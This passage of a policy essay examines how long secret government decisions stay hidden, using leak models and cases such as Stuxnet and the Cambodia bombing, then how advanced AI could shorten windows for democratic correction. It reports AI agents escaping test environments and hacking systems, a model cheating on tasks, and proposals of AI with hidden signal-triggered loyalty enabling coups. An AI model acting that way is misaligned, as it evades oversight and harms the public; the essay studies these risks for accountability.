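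Bessent's promise that a human being will be involved in the decision would not change the American rule, even if it were binding. A president who ordered a first strike without consulting anyone would still satisfy the promise.

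## Whether exposure comes before the chance to correct has passed

A democracy can correct a secret decision only if people find out and respond while there is still something to correct. The exposure lag is the time from the secret act until the public or its representatives learn of it. The correction lag is the time from then until an effective response. Together they have to be shorter than the correction window, which is the time from the act to the point after which nobody can undo it:

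exposure lag + correction lag < correction window

A missile cannot be recalled after launch, but a wrongly held prisoner can be released for as long as they live. Release does not restore the time already served.

Whether exposure comes in time depends on the kind of correction sought, because the chances to correct a single act can end at different times. Suppose a government secretly bombs a neighbouring country for a year. Exposure after the first night comes too late to save the first village, but it could still help stop the remaining raids. Voters can punish the president at the next election, and prosecutors can usually bring charges until a time limit expires, which is five years for most American federal crimes. The rules for future wars can be changed much later.

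### What makes the delays longer or shorter

How long a secret act takes to come out depends on how many people know about it and whether it leaves traces that outsiders can find. Nobody can hide the destruction of a city, but a spoken promise between two diplomats leaves no physical trace. What Pozen calls a deep secret also takes longer to come out, because outsiders have no reason to look for it.

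Even people who know what to look for may wait years to get it. The National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government files, asked in 1993 for documents on Eisenhower's advance delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons and received some of them in 2001.

The correction lag depends mostly on proof and votes. Officials can deny a report that comes without documents, and legislators who believe it still have to assemble a majority. Congress took 115 days to pass a resolution against the Iran war, even though the war was public from the start.

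The time available to correct a secret decision depends on the kind of act, but officials have some control over it. They can finish an operation before anyone has time to object, or proceed in stages so that it can still be stopped.

### Estimating how long a secret will last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offered a simple model of the exposure lag. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings, but the model applies to any secret that a group has to keep. If N people know the secret and each has a yearly chance p of giving it away, on purpose or by accident, the chance of exposure by year t is

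1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, so φ is the chance that at least one of them leaks. Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and uses the exponential to get the chance of at least one leak in t years.

His lowest estimate of p was about 4 in a million and his highest about 245 in a million. Over four years they give very different results:

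| People who know | Chance of exposure, p = 4 in a million | Chance of exposure, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 3,000 | 4.7% | 88% |
| 30,000 | 36% | 98% |

The formula has a small flaw, because φ is a probability and Grimes uses it as a rate. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives even a secret shared by an entire country a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first year. The flaw hardly matters for small groups. Multiplying the yearly chances of secrecy directly gives the 30,000 people a 38 per cent chance of exposure instead of 36. For the 411,000 people he assigned to a moon-landing hoax, the same method cuts the time to near-certain exposure from 3.7 years to about 1.8.

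Grimes also made an error when he tried to allow for conspirators dying off. He let N fall over time but kept multiplying the latest φ by the whole period, so in his curves the chance that the secret had already come out went down as the years passed. A reader posting as nmrqip, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes acknowledged in *Correction* (2016) that the risk should be added up year by year. The formula for a constant N was unaffected. With the error fixed, a one-off plot by about 1,328 people with an average age of 40 has a 5 per cent chance of coming out within ten years.

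A worse problem is how Grimes estimated p. He used three scandals: the PRISM internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, which left black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI. He assumed that each had an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and he deliberately overestimated how many people knew. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. Nobody outside the agency knows how many of them knew about the programme, but if only 300 did, p would be a hundred times higher. A secret shared by 300 people would then have a 36 per cent chance of exposure over four years under his model, instead of 0.5 per cent.

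All three secrets also came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so the sample may make leaks look more common than they are. Grimes admits this possibility but thinks his inflated headcounts more than offset it, and he may be right, though there is no way to check.

The model also treats leaks as independent of each other. People who share a secret usually work in the same place and watch what happens to each other, so one prosecution can deter a whole office from leaking, and one successful leak may encourage others. The risk of a leak probably changes with events as well, since officials have more reason to talk when a war is going badly or when they have just lost their jobs.

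The model's numbers are too uncertain to predict when a particular secret will come out. The model is more useful for showing that a secret shared by ten people can easily outlast the careers of everyone who knows it, while one shared by thousands probably cannot.

### Five secret decisions

The dates of five American decisions show how the timing condition works in practice:

| Decision | Act | Exposure | Last useful correction | What exposure was in time for |
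|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missile trade | 27 October 1962 | Hints in 1970–71, admissions in 1988–89 | 24 April 1963, when the last missile in Turkey came down | The historical record |
| Secret bombing of Cambodia | From 18 March 1969 | Press report in May 1969, testimony in July 1973 | 26 May 1970, when the secret raids ended | The press report: stopping the raids, though nobody did. The testimony: new limits on presidents |
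| Warrantless wiretapping | From October 2001 | December 2005 | November 2004 for voters judging Bush; no fixed date for the programme | Changing the programme, but not the election |
| Stuxnet | By 2007, until 2010 | Code found in June 2010, attributed in June 2012 | Before the first sabotage | Protecting other computers and setting later rules |
| Advance nuclear delegation | Approved 1956–59 | Documents in 1998, some scholars earlier | Any day before a commander used it | Debating any instructions still in force |

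The Jupiter trade helped end the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, promised the Soviet ambassador that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months if the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba. According to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), only nine American officials knew of the promise. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how they kept it secret. Robert Kennedy handed back a Soviet letter that confirmed the deal. The president misled all three living former presidents about it and secretly edited a magazine article that attacked his own UN ambassador for having wanted a trade.

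Many people guessed that there had been a deal. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and found that almost everyone he spoke to believed it. Some American senators did too, but the secretaries of state and defence told Congress there had been no deal. The National Security Archive (2023) dates the removal of the last missile in Turkey to 24 April 1963. After that, a critic could hardly have asked for the missiles back, since submarines had replaced them.

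Supporters of secrecy can reasonably cite this case in their favor. The deal helped two governments step back from nuclear war, and publicity might have wrecked it. But because the deal stayed secret, Americans spent 25 years drawing lessons from a crisis in which the other side had supposedly backed down without a deal. Theodore Sorensen, a former White House adviser, cut the deal from Robert Kennedy's diary before its publication as a book.

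The bombing of Cambodia came to light much faster, but the exposure made little difference. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* explains that American B-52 crews received briefings for targets in South Vietnam and then changed course in flight, while the official reports listed the original targets. On 9 May 1969, 52 days after the raids began, William Beecher reported them in the *New York Times*. According to *Reporter breaks news of secret bombing in Cambodia*, Kissinger, by then President Nixon's adviser, asked the FBI within hours to find Beecher's sources. The government tapped the telephones of officials and reporters, and the raids went on for another year.

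Proof came in July 1973, when, American Heritage reports, a retired major named Hal Knight told a Senate committee that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. The secret raids had been over for three years. Congress had already voted at the end of June to cut off money for the open bombing that followed them, but Knight's testimony came in time to strengthen the case for the War Powers Resolution that November. A year later the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against impeaching Nixon over the secret bombing.

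The wiretapping programme was exposed too late for the 2004 election but in time for Congress to act on it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the NSA intercept Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants that a 1978 law required. The *New York Times* knew about the programme before the November 2004 election but held the story for more than a year, partly because officials warned that publication would help terrorists. Voters therefore re-elected Bush without knowing about the programme, which was still running when the paper published the story in December 2005. In January 2007 the government placed the surveillance under a special court, and in 2008 Congress passed a law that permitted much of it and shielded telephone companies from lawsuits. Congress decided the question in public, though opponents of the surveillance may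 not call the result a correction.

Hagen uses the NSA to attack Grimes's assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the agency's access to the company's network. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. Hagen says little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. This understates the effect of the earlier reports, which led to the 2008 law, but he is right about the value of proof. Congress did not vote to end the bulk collection of telephone records, which also dated from 2001, until 2015.

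Eisenhower's nuclear delegation differs from the other four because nobody ever used it. The chance to correct it would have ended the day a commander did, and nobody could have known that date beforehand. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that officials saw the danger. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". The instructions still remained in force through the Cuban missile crisis. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, but recommended an updated version to President Johnson in 1964.

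Insiders eventually fixed the worst part of the instructions themselves. Burr reports in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012) that the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was accidental or non-nuclear, and regardless of which country was responsible. In October 1968, Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously asked him to change this, and he agreed the next day. This is good evidence for the view that officials can be trusted to check each other in secret, but the country had lived with the risk for years, and the public didn't learn about the fault or its repair until 44 years later.

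### Stuxnet, a secret first use

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged machinery at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Experts usually count it as the first cyberattack known to have destroyed industrial equipment. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, compared its use to August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, although Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone.

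Natanz enriches uranium in thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at high speed. Its control computers had no connection to the internet, so the Stuxnet worm had to reach them through routes such as infected USB sticks. The security company Symantec found that an early version was in circulation by November 2007. That version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges while replaying normal readings to the operators. Versions from 2009 and 2010 changed the speed of the rotors instead. Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges around the end of 2009, and its engineers apparently did not know why so many were failing.

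Outsiders had some warning in January 2009, when the journalist David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that Bush had approved covert efforts to undermine computer systems used by Iran's nuclear programme. Readers could have known about these efforts, but not that they involved a new kind of weapon or that it had already been released.

Stuxnet was discovered because it spread too far. In June 2010 a small security company in Belarus found the worm while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. No insider had to talk, so Grimes's formula, which leaves out discovery by outsiders, would not have covered this case. By the end of September, the worm had infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. Independent researchers analyzed the code over several months and concluded that it was built to sabotage centrifuges. Software companies fixed the flaws the worm had used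 to spread.

The discovery of Stuxnet did not reveal who had decided to use it. Two years later, in June 2012, Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had built it together in a programme called Olympic Games, which Bush had started and Barack Obama had expanded. According to Sanger, in 2010, after the worm escaped, Obama asked his advisers whether to stop, and he chose to continue. So one correction was still possible, but only the people inside the programme knew enough to make it.

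Officials responded to Sanger's report mainly by searching for his sources. Senators from both parties complained about leaks, and within about a week the attorney general assigned two federal prosecutors to investigate. In 2016 General James Cartwright, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his conversations with reporters. Obama pardoned him in January 2017. Nobody faced charges for the attack itself, and the American government has never formally acknowledged it.

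There is a serious case for hiding the operation from Iran, which could have protected Natanz within days if it had known of the plan. American officials also hoped that sabotage would keep Israel from bombing the plant. An air raid would probably have killed people and might have started a war. But these arguments do not explain why the public needed to wait until 2012 to debate whether the United States, whose own power stations and factories run on similar computers, should be the first to use such a weapon.

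By the time Stuxnet was exposed, it was too late to decide against being the first state known to have destroyed machinery with code. Iran could replace its centrifuges, but nobody could undo that precedent or recover the copies of Stuxnet that anyone could study. New rules could still affect later attacks. In October 2012 Obama signed a secret directive requiring the president's approval for cyber operations with serious consequences, which the public learned about through Snowden in 2013. Since 2017 the Pentagon has had to notify congressional committees within 48 hours of certain offensive cyber operations, but the requirement does not apply to covert action, which Stuxnet probably was.

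### Continuing programmes and single acts

Late exposure does far more good when a programme is still running than when the harm is already done. Suppose a surveillance programme is set to last ten years and would do equal harm each year. If the public finds out after four years and takes another year to stop it, half of the harm is prevented. If all the harm happens on the first day, stopping the programme after five years prevents none of it.

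Whether exposure comes in time for correction explains much of the difference between the cases. The wiretapping story appeared more than four years after the programme began and still led to changes. The Jupiter trade was a single bargain that both sides had carried out within six months, so 25 more years of secrecy made no difference to the missiles. Expected exposure may deter officials from either kind of decision, but if it doesn't, the public can stop only a programme that is still running.

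Many programmes are a series of single acts. The deaths from each raid on Cambodia could not be undone, and stopping the campaign in May 1969 would have saved only the later victims. That is still a strong reason to expose a programme quickly, since each week of delay allows more irreversible harm.

A programme can also lead up to an act that nobody can reverse. Congress could have ended the Manhattan Project at any time before August 1945, and Olympic Games was an ordinary budget item until someone released the code. Critics who assume they can always stop such a programme next year may lose their chance overnight. Their deadline is the first use, however long the programme would otherwise run.

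Secret programmes, like wars, become harder to stop as they age. By 2008, Congress was deciding whether to give up surveillance that officials described as essential.

### Do secrets that need many people come out early?

A defender of later accountability may answer that the most dangerous acts are the hardest to hide. A government cannot fight a war or build a new weapon with nine people. By Grimes's lower estimate of how often people leak, about 2,500 people can share a secret for five years before the risk of exposure passes 5 per cent. By his higher estimate, the number is far smaller. If large projects leak, the public should usually hear of them while it can still object.

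This argument is a good one for projects that take years to prepare, because a leak during preparation comes before the act, when the decision can still be reversed. Even a few extra months of preparation give more people a chance to have second thoughts.

But a project can employ many people and inform only a few. The air force units that dismantled the Jupiter missiles did not know about the deal with the Soviet Union, and neither did the Pentagon lawyer in charge of the removal. McNamara later recalled telling the lawyer not to ask why he had been given the job. If all 130,000 workers on the Manhattan Project had known its purpose, even Grimes's lower estimate would imply about a 70 per cent chance of exposure within three years. Few of them knew it, and the important leaks went to Moscow. The chance of exposure depends on how many people understand the plan, and advanced AI may reduce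 even the number needed to carry it out.

Exposure before an irreversible act can still come too late to prevent it. If 30,000 people learn of a plan one week before the act, Grimes's lower estimate gives only about a 0.2 per cent chance of a leak in that week. The real chance is probably higher, because an imminent attack would trouble some people more than an old file does. But the leaker would still have to convince others in time for them to respond.

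The Bay of Pigs invasion shows how hard it is to stop a secret operation even when the press reports on it beforehand. On 7 April 1961, ten days before the landing, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Cuban exiles were training to attack Fidel Castro's government. The editors had cut the reporter's references to the CIA and his statement that the invasion was imminent. Congress did not intervene, and Kennedy went ahead. After the defeat, he told one of the paper's editors that printing more about the operation might have saved the country from a colossal mistake.

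## How advanced AI would change speed, secrecy and the number of people needed

Most of the secret acts described so far took months or years to prepare and needed many people, and outside experts usually knew roughly what was technically possible. This gave the public a better chance of finding out in time. Advanced AI could let a small group prepare an act faster, using tools that outsiders do not know exist.

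### Doubling times and terms of office

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (March 2025) introduced it by timing people with relevant expertise on mostly software tasks, then giving the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

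The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At that pace, a horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months, which is tenfold a year. The table applies this to some of the periods in which democracies respond to events:

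| Period | Length | Growth in time horizon at this pace |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the resolution against the Iran war | 115 days | About 2 times |
| A term in the House of Representatives | 2 years | About 100 times |
| A presidential term | 4 years | About 10,000 times |
| Exposure of the warrantless wiretapping | Just over 4 years | About 15,000 times |

The table compares two calendars and is not a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Ten thousand times 27 hours is about 135 years of full-time work, which is too long to check by timing people on such tasks. But the comparison shows why speed matters for accountability. Elections come at fixed intervals, and legislatures need time to assemble a majority. If Congress takes two years to write rules for an AI system that has just become known, the owner will probably have replaced that system several times.

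The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. The essay *METR Time Horizons* had already put growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026 and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared by November.

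The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over two years, that raises the implied growth from roughly a hundredfold to nearly three hundredfold. The difficulty of a tenfold increase also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

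It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond software. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of them useful. A group planning a secret war would need to judge how an enemy and its own public would react, which is very different from programming.

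AI systems also have shorter time horizons on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to check benchmark estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times too long. At the current pace of progress, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of about a year and a half, but Naam also found that the gap was widening.

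### What laboratories have that the public has not seen

AI companies usually use their newest models themselves before anyone else can, a practice called internal deployment. How much outsiders know about these models depends mainly on what the companies choose to tell them.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), this was because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general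 use.

In Pozen's terms, Mythos Preview was a shallow secret. Most people could not use it, but they knew it existed and why Anthropic was restricting it, and the company briefed the staff of a House committee. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, later said publicly on 11 June that the NSA's director had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. No agency has confirmed this. If an attack can succeed that fast, only people already watching the network have any chance of stopping it.

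On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased mathematics model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported. Outsiders knew that AI was getting better at mathematics, but they could not have known how far this model had got until OpenAI decided to publish. The delay probably harmed nobody, but a company could keep an equally large advance in hacking or weapons design secret too.

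Something similar has happened in cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how much time passed between discovery and disclosure.

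Independent reviewers can partly narrow the gap. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

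*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the same summary, AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The public has this estimate, but critics who doubt it cannot check most of the evidence.

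The government also withholds some information from outsiders. The *CAISI Letter* (June 2026), from Senator Budd's office, describes an executive order under which the NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share official assessments of the most capable models with developers and researchers.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this kind of secrecy could become far more dangerous. His *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically had a major new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. At the current pace measured by METR, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 5.7 over such a delay.

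He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer than that while using it to automate their research and build stronger systems. Their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and attempts to shut them down. They would probably tell the White House, however, because a president who knew nothing might stop the project if an employee complained. A president who was already involved would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor.

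As a result, a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They would have to decide, for example, whether the AI should always obey, and whether it should side with the company or the government if they disagreed. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was an AI whose goals differed from what its makers intended, without the makers noticing. Such an AI might prevent anyone from correcting the mistake.

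Even if the AI did what its makers wanted, they would hold unprecedented power. They might intend to share it, but then worry about standing trial for risks they had taken along the way and ask the AI how to avoid that. The prospect of punishment would give them a reason to keep their power. Plotters in an ordinary coup have the same incentive, but the AI's makers might not have wanted to seize power at first.

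Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He feared that openness would start a race and that whoever cut the most corners on safety would win it. He also thought the best protection against bad people using AGI to take power was for good people to build it first. By 2025 he believed that rivals were already racing about as fast as they could, and that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse their power. He expected the Chinese government to learn the secrets anyway, much as Soviet spies knew more about the Manhattan Project than most of Congress did.

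He wanted companies to publish what their internal models could do and why they thought those models were safe, but not the model weights, the files that would let anyone run the system. He also wanted them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. He accepted that these measures would help some bad actors, and he was more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular remedy.

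His argument depends heavily on the claim that foreign governments will find out anyway. If China already knows about a system, secrecy mainly keeps the information from Americans. But American companies probably spy on each other less than China spies on them, so an announcement could still help a domestic rival catch up. Knowing that a system exists is much less useful to a rival than knowing how to build it, which supports keeping technical methods secret but does little to justify hiding the system's existence.

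One reader of the essay raised a different objection, that power will belong to whoever chooses the AI's goals, and that if the company tells the president, the president may take control. The reader added that telling the whole public might not prevent this either, because no institution can turn the wishes of millions of people into goals for an AI. The objection has some force, since people can hear about a plan in time and still be unable to stop it, but they have even less chance of stopping a plan they have not heard of.

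### People who can refuse

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to end Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms by seizing power in Moscow. They needed the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. Even dictators have to rely on soldiers, police and clerks, and any of them may refuse an order or tell somebody about it.

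Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey only that leader, a property they call *singular loyalty*. Even if everyone knew about the replacement, the people whose refusal would have stopped an illegal order would no longer hold those posts.

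They also describe *secret loyalty*, in which AI systems appear to follow the law but covertly serve one person. A developer could build this loyalty in before selling the systems to an army, and the systems could pass it on to models they help train. Tests might miss a loyalty that appears only when that person gives a signal. The public would then learn of it during the coup, when it might be too late to correct it.

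A small group could also gain power through *exclusive access* to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. The group would need fewer human experts, and outsiders would not have equally good tools for working out what it was doing.

The number of people an illegal act requires can greatly affect whether it goes ahead. Suppose it needs N people, each independently refuses with probability q, and a single refusal would stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is (1 − q)^N. If q is 1 per cent, a plan that needs 500 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of going ahead. One that needs 50 people has a 61 per cent chance, and one that needs 5 has a 95 per cent chance.

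Real plots are more robust than this, because a commander can usually replace one officer who refuses. But replacing staff with AI also helps plotters in other ways. Fewer people can leak, and in Grimes's model the chance of exposure falls almost in proportion to the number of people involved when the group is small. AI would also replace many of the subordinates who are easiest to deter.

A thousand copies of one AI model, unlike a thousand people, will tend to accept or refuse the same order together because they have the same training. This could make AI a better safeguard than people, since an army whose AI systems reliably refused unlawful orders would not depend on the courage of individual lieutenants. But whoever controls the training would also control the safeguard, and a secret loyalty trained into the model would affect every copy.

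AI is already doing some work that used to need people. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company based this estimate on its own models' ratings, which could be too high or too low.

If Anthropic keeps the same researchers and each of them supervises more work, the company has as many potential whistleblowers as before, so the estimate does not mean that a quarter of them have left. But fewer of them may understand any one secret project. Governments also say they will keep people involved. An NSA official named Kosiba told Defense One (2026) in August that the agency would always need a human to "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complied with the law. One person checking the work of many AI systems could catch an illegal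 programme, but a superior who wanted to continue it would only have to persuade or replace that person.

### Secrets about AI that came out

Secrets about AI still come out, and one involving the NSA did so within months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the Trump administration and the leading laboratories began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work.

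Anthropic's cryptography research has been on hold since October and Google's since November, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had also paused. On 2 December, the NSA and several technology companies warned the public about weak encryption. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research.

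The public learned of the request about two months after Anthropic paused its work. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that researchers were frustrated by the delay, which may be why some people talked. The decision is also easy to reverse because a laboratory can restart its research. Critics therefore learned of it in time to influence it. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, has already argued that the NSA's plans would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

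This is good evidence that AI companies cannot keep whatever they want secret indefinitely. But the government had planned to make part of the story public, and the researchers had a professional reason to complain about a ban on their work. People who are happy with a secret project have less reason to talk. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The public still does not know which models the government objected to or why.

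The officials had a strong case for keeping the details secret. Nobody can take back a published method of attack, and criminals could use it before banks and websites have changed their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to finish moving their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. Even the general warning of 2 December caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Such a danger can justify hiding a method for some months, but it is a weaker reason to hide the government's power to block models.

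Companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's brief report on one breach of its own infrastructure, on 19 July, during a test of hacking ability. The report was public by November. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to investigate both companies, so disclosure had led to some official response within months. That response may also discourage other companies from disclosing incidents, and outsiders cannot count the ones that go unreported.

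Large data centres are harder to hide than software because they need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Outside researchers can also estimate their capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre. A government would therefore find it hard to build a huge AI project unnoticed. But people can see a huge site without knowing what it is for, as happened at Oak Ridge. An existing data centre can switch from serving customers to secret research without any change to the building.

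AI can also speed up oversight. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of the model cheating on its tasks and helped METR judge that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. A committee or a newspaper could use similar tools to search thousands of documents in a day. This would shorten the wait for proof after a leak, a wait that delayed the response in several of the earlier cases. However, overseers would still need access to the records, and METR warned that its own methods would need considerable work as models improved.

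### Whether constitutional checks would hold

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for trusting the American government with such systems in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to take charge of some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and thought this was better than leaving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a private company. He argued that a company's chief executive might become powerful enough to overthrow the government, while government power has limits that Americans have tested over more than two centuries, including courts, elections, a separation of powers and a military chain of command.

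He was right that a company's chief executive answers to fewer people than a president does. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and Congress does not control a company's budget. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agrees that some of these decisions belong to the state. Geo News quotes him as saying in December 2026 that the government was right to decide how code-breaking research proceeds and "who sees what when".

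Two and a half years later, the government has more influence over unreleased models than most people knew, though it has not taken over the laboratories. Members of Congress have learned more about advanced AI than most of their predecessors did about the atomic bomb, and Warner was free to repeat publicly what the NSA's director had told him. This gives Aschenbrenner's view some support.

But the executive branch made nearly all the known decisions about the cryptography research, and it made them in private. Courts cannot review a request they do not know about, and Congress cannot easily control a power that the administration uses in secret. The same administration did not tell congressional leaders about the Venezuela raid beforehand.

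Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power, which raises a more basic problem than secrecy. The constitution divides power between institutions, but each institution relies on people outside it to carry out its decisions. A judge who orders a president to release a prisoner needs officials who will open the cell. If AI systems that obeyed only the president replaced those officials, the president could ignore the order and keep the prisoner locked up. We can learn little about this situation from two centuries of experience, because every American president has needed human subordinates to govern.

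Aschenbrenner could reply that the government need not build such systems and that Congress could forbid them. That is true, but a ban would be much easier to impose before a president had them than afterwards.

### Which delays AI has already changed

AI has already affected the exposure lag, mainly by making a short lag more harmful. A company can now hold an important capability for months while outsiders know little about it. That is short compared with how long the Jupiter missile trade stayed secret, but at the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles or triples in four to six months, so by the time the public hears about one model, its developer may be using a much better one.

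There is little sign that AI has shortened the correction lag. AI can help people read documents and draft laws, but a legislature still has to find a majority. By the end of 2026, Congress had passed none of the major bills on the most advanced AI.

The window for correcting a decision has probably become shorter for attacks on software, given how quickly recent models find and exploit flaws. A shorter window for wars, new weapons and seizures of power is still conjecture. Better software alone does not remove the delays of moving armies and manufacturing equipment.

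The effect of AI on the number of people needed is also mostly conjecture. AI does a growing share of research, but there is no documented case of a government using it to replace people who would have refused an illegal order or exposed it. Singular and secret loyalties are plausible dangers, but nobody is known to have given an AI system either one.

The largest uncertainty is whether AI will keep accelerating its own development. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. If the extrapolation is right, a company or government with a six-month lead might extend it faster than anyone else could respond.

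## Whether a strategic lead can become permanent: the atomic monopoly and AI

If a secret decision gave one group a permanent lead over everyone else, no later government could reverse it. The American atomic monopoly is the best-documented case for judging how long a lead in a decisive weapon lasts. It lasted a little over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Most forecasters had expected it to last longer.

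### How long officials expected the monopoly to last

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
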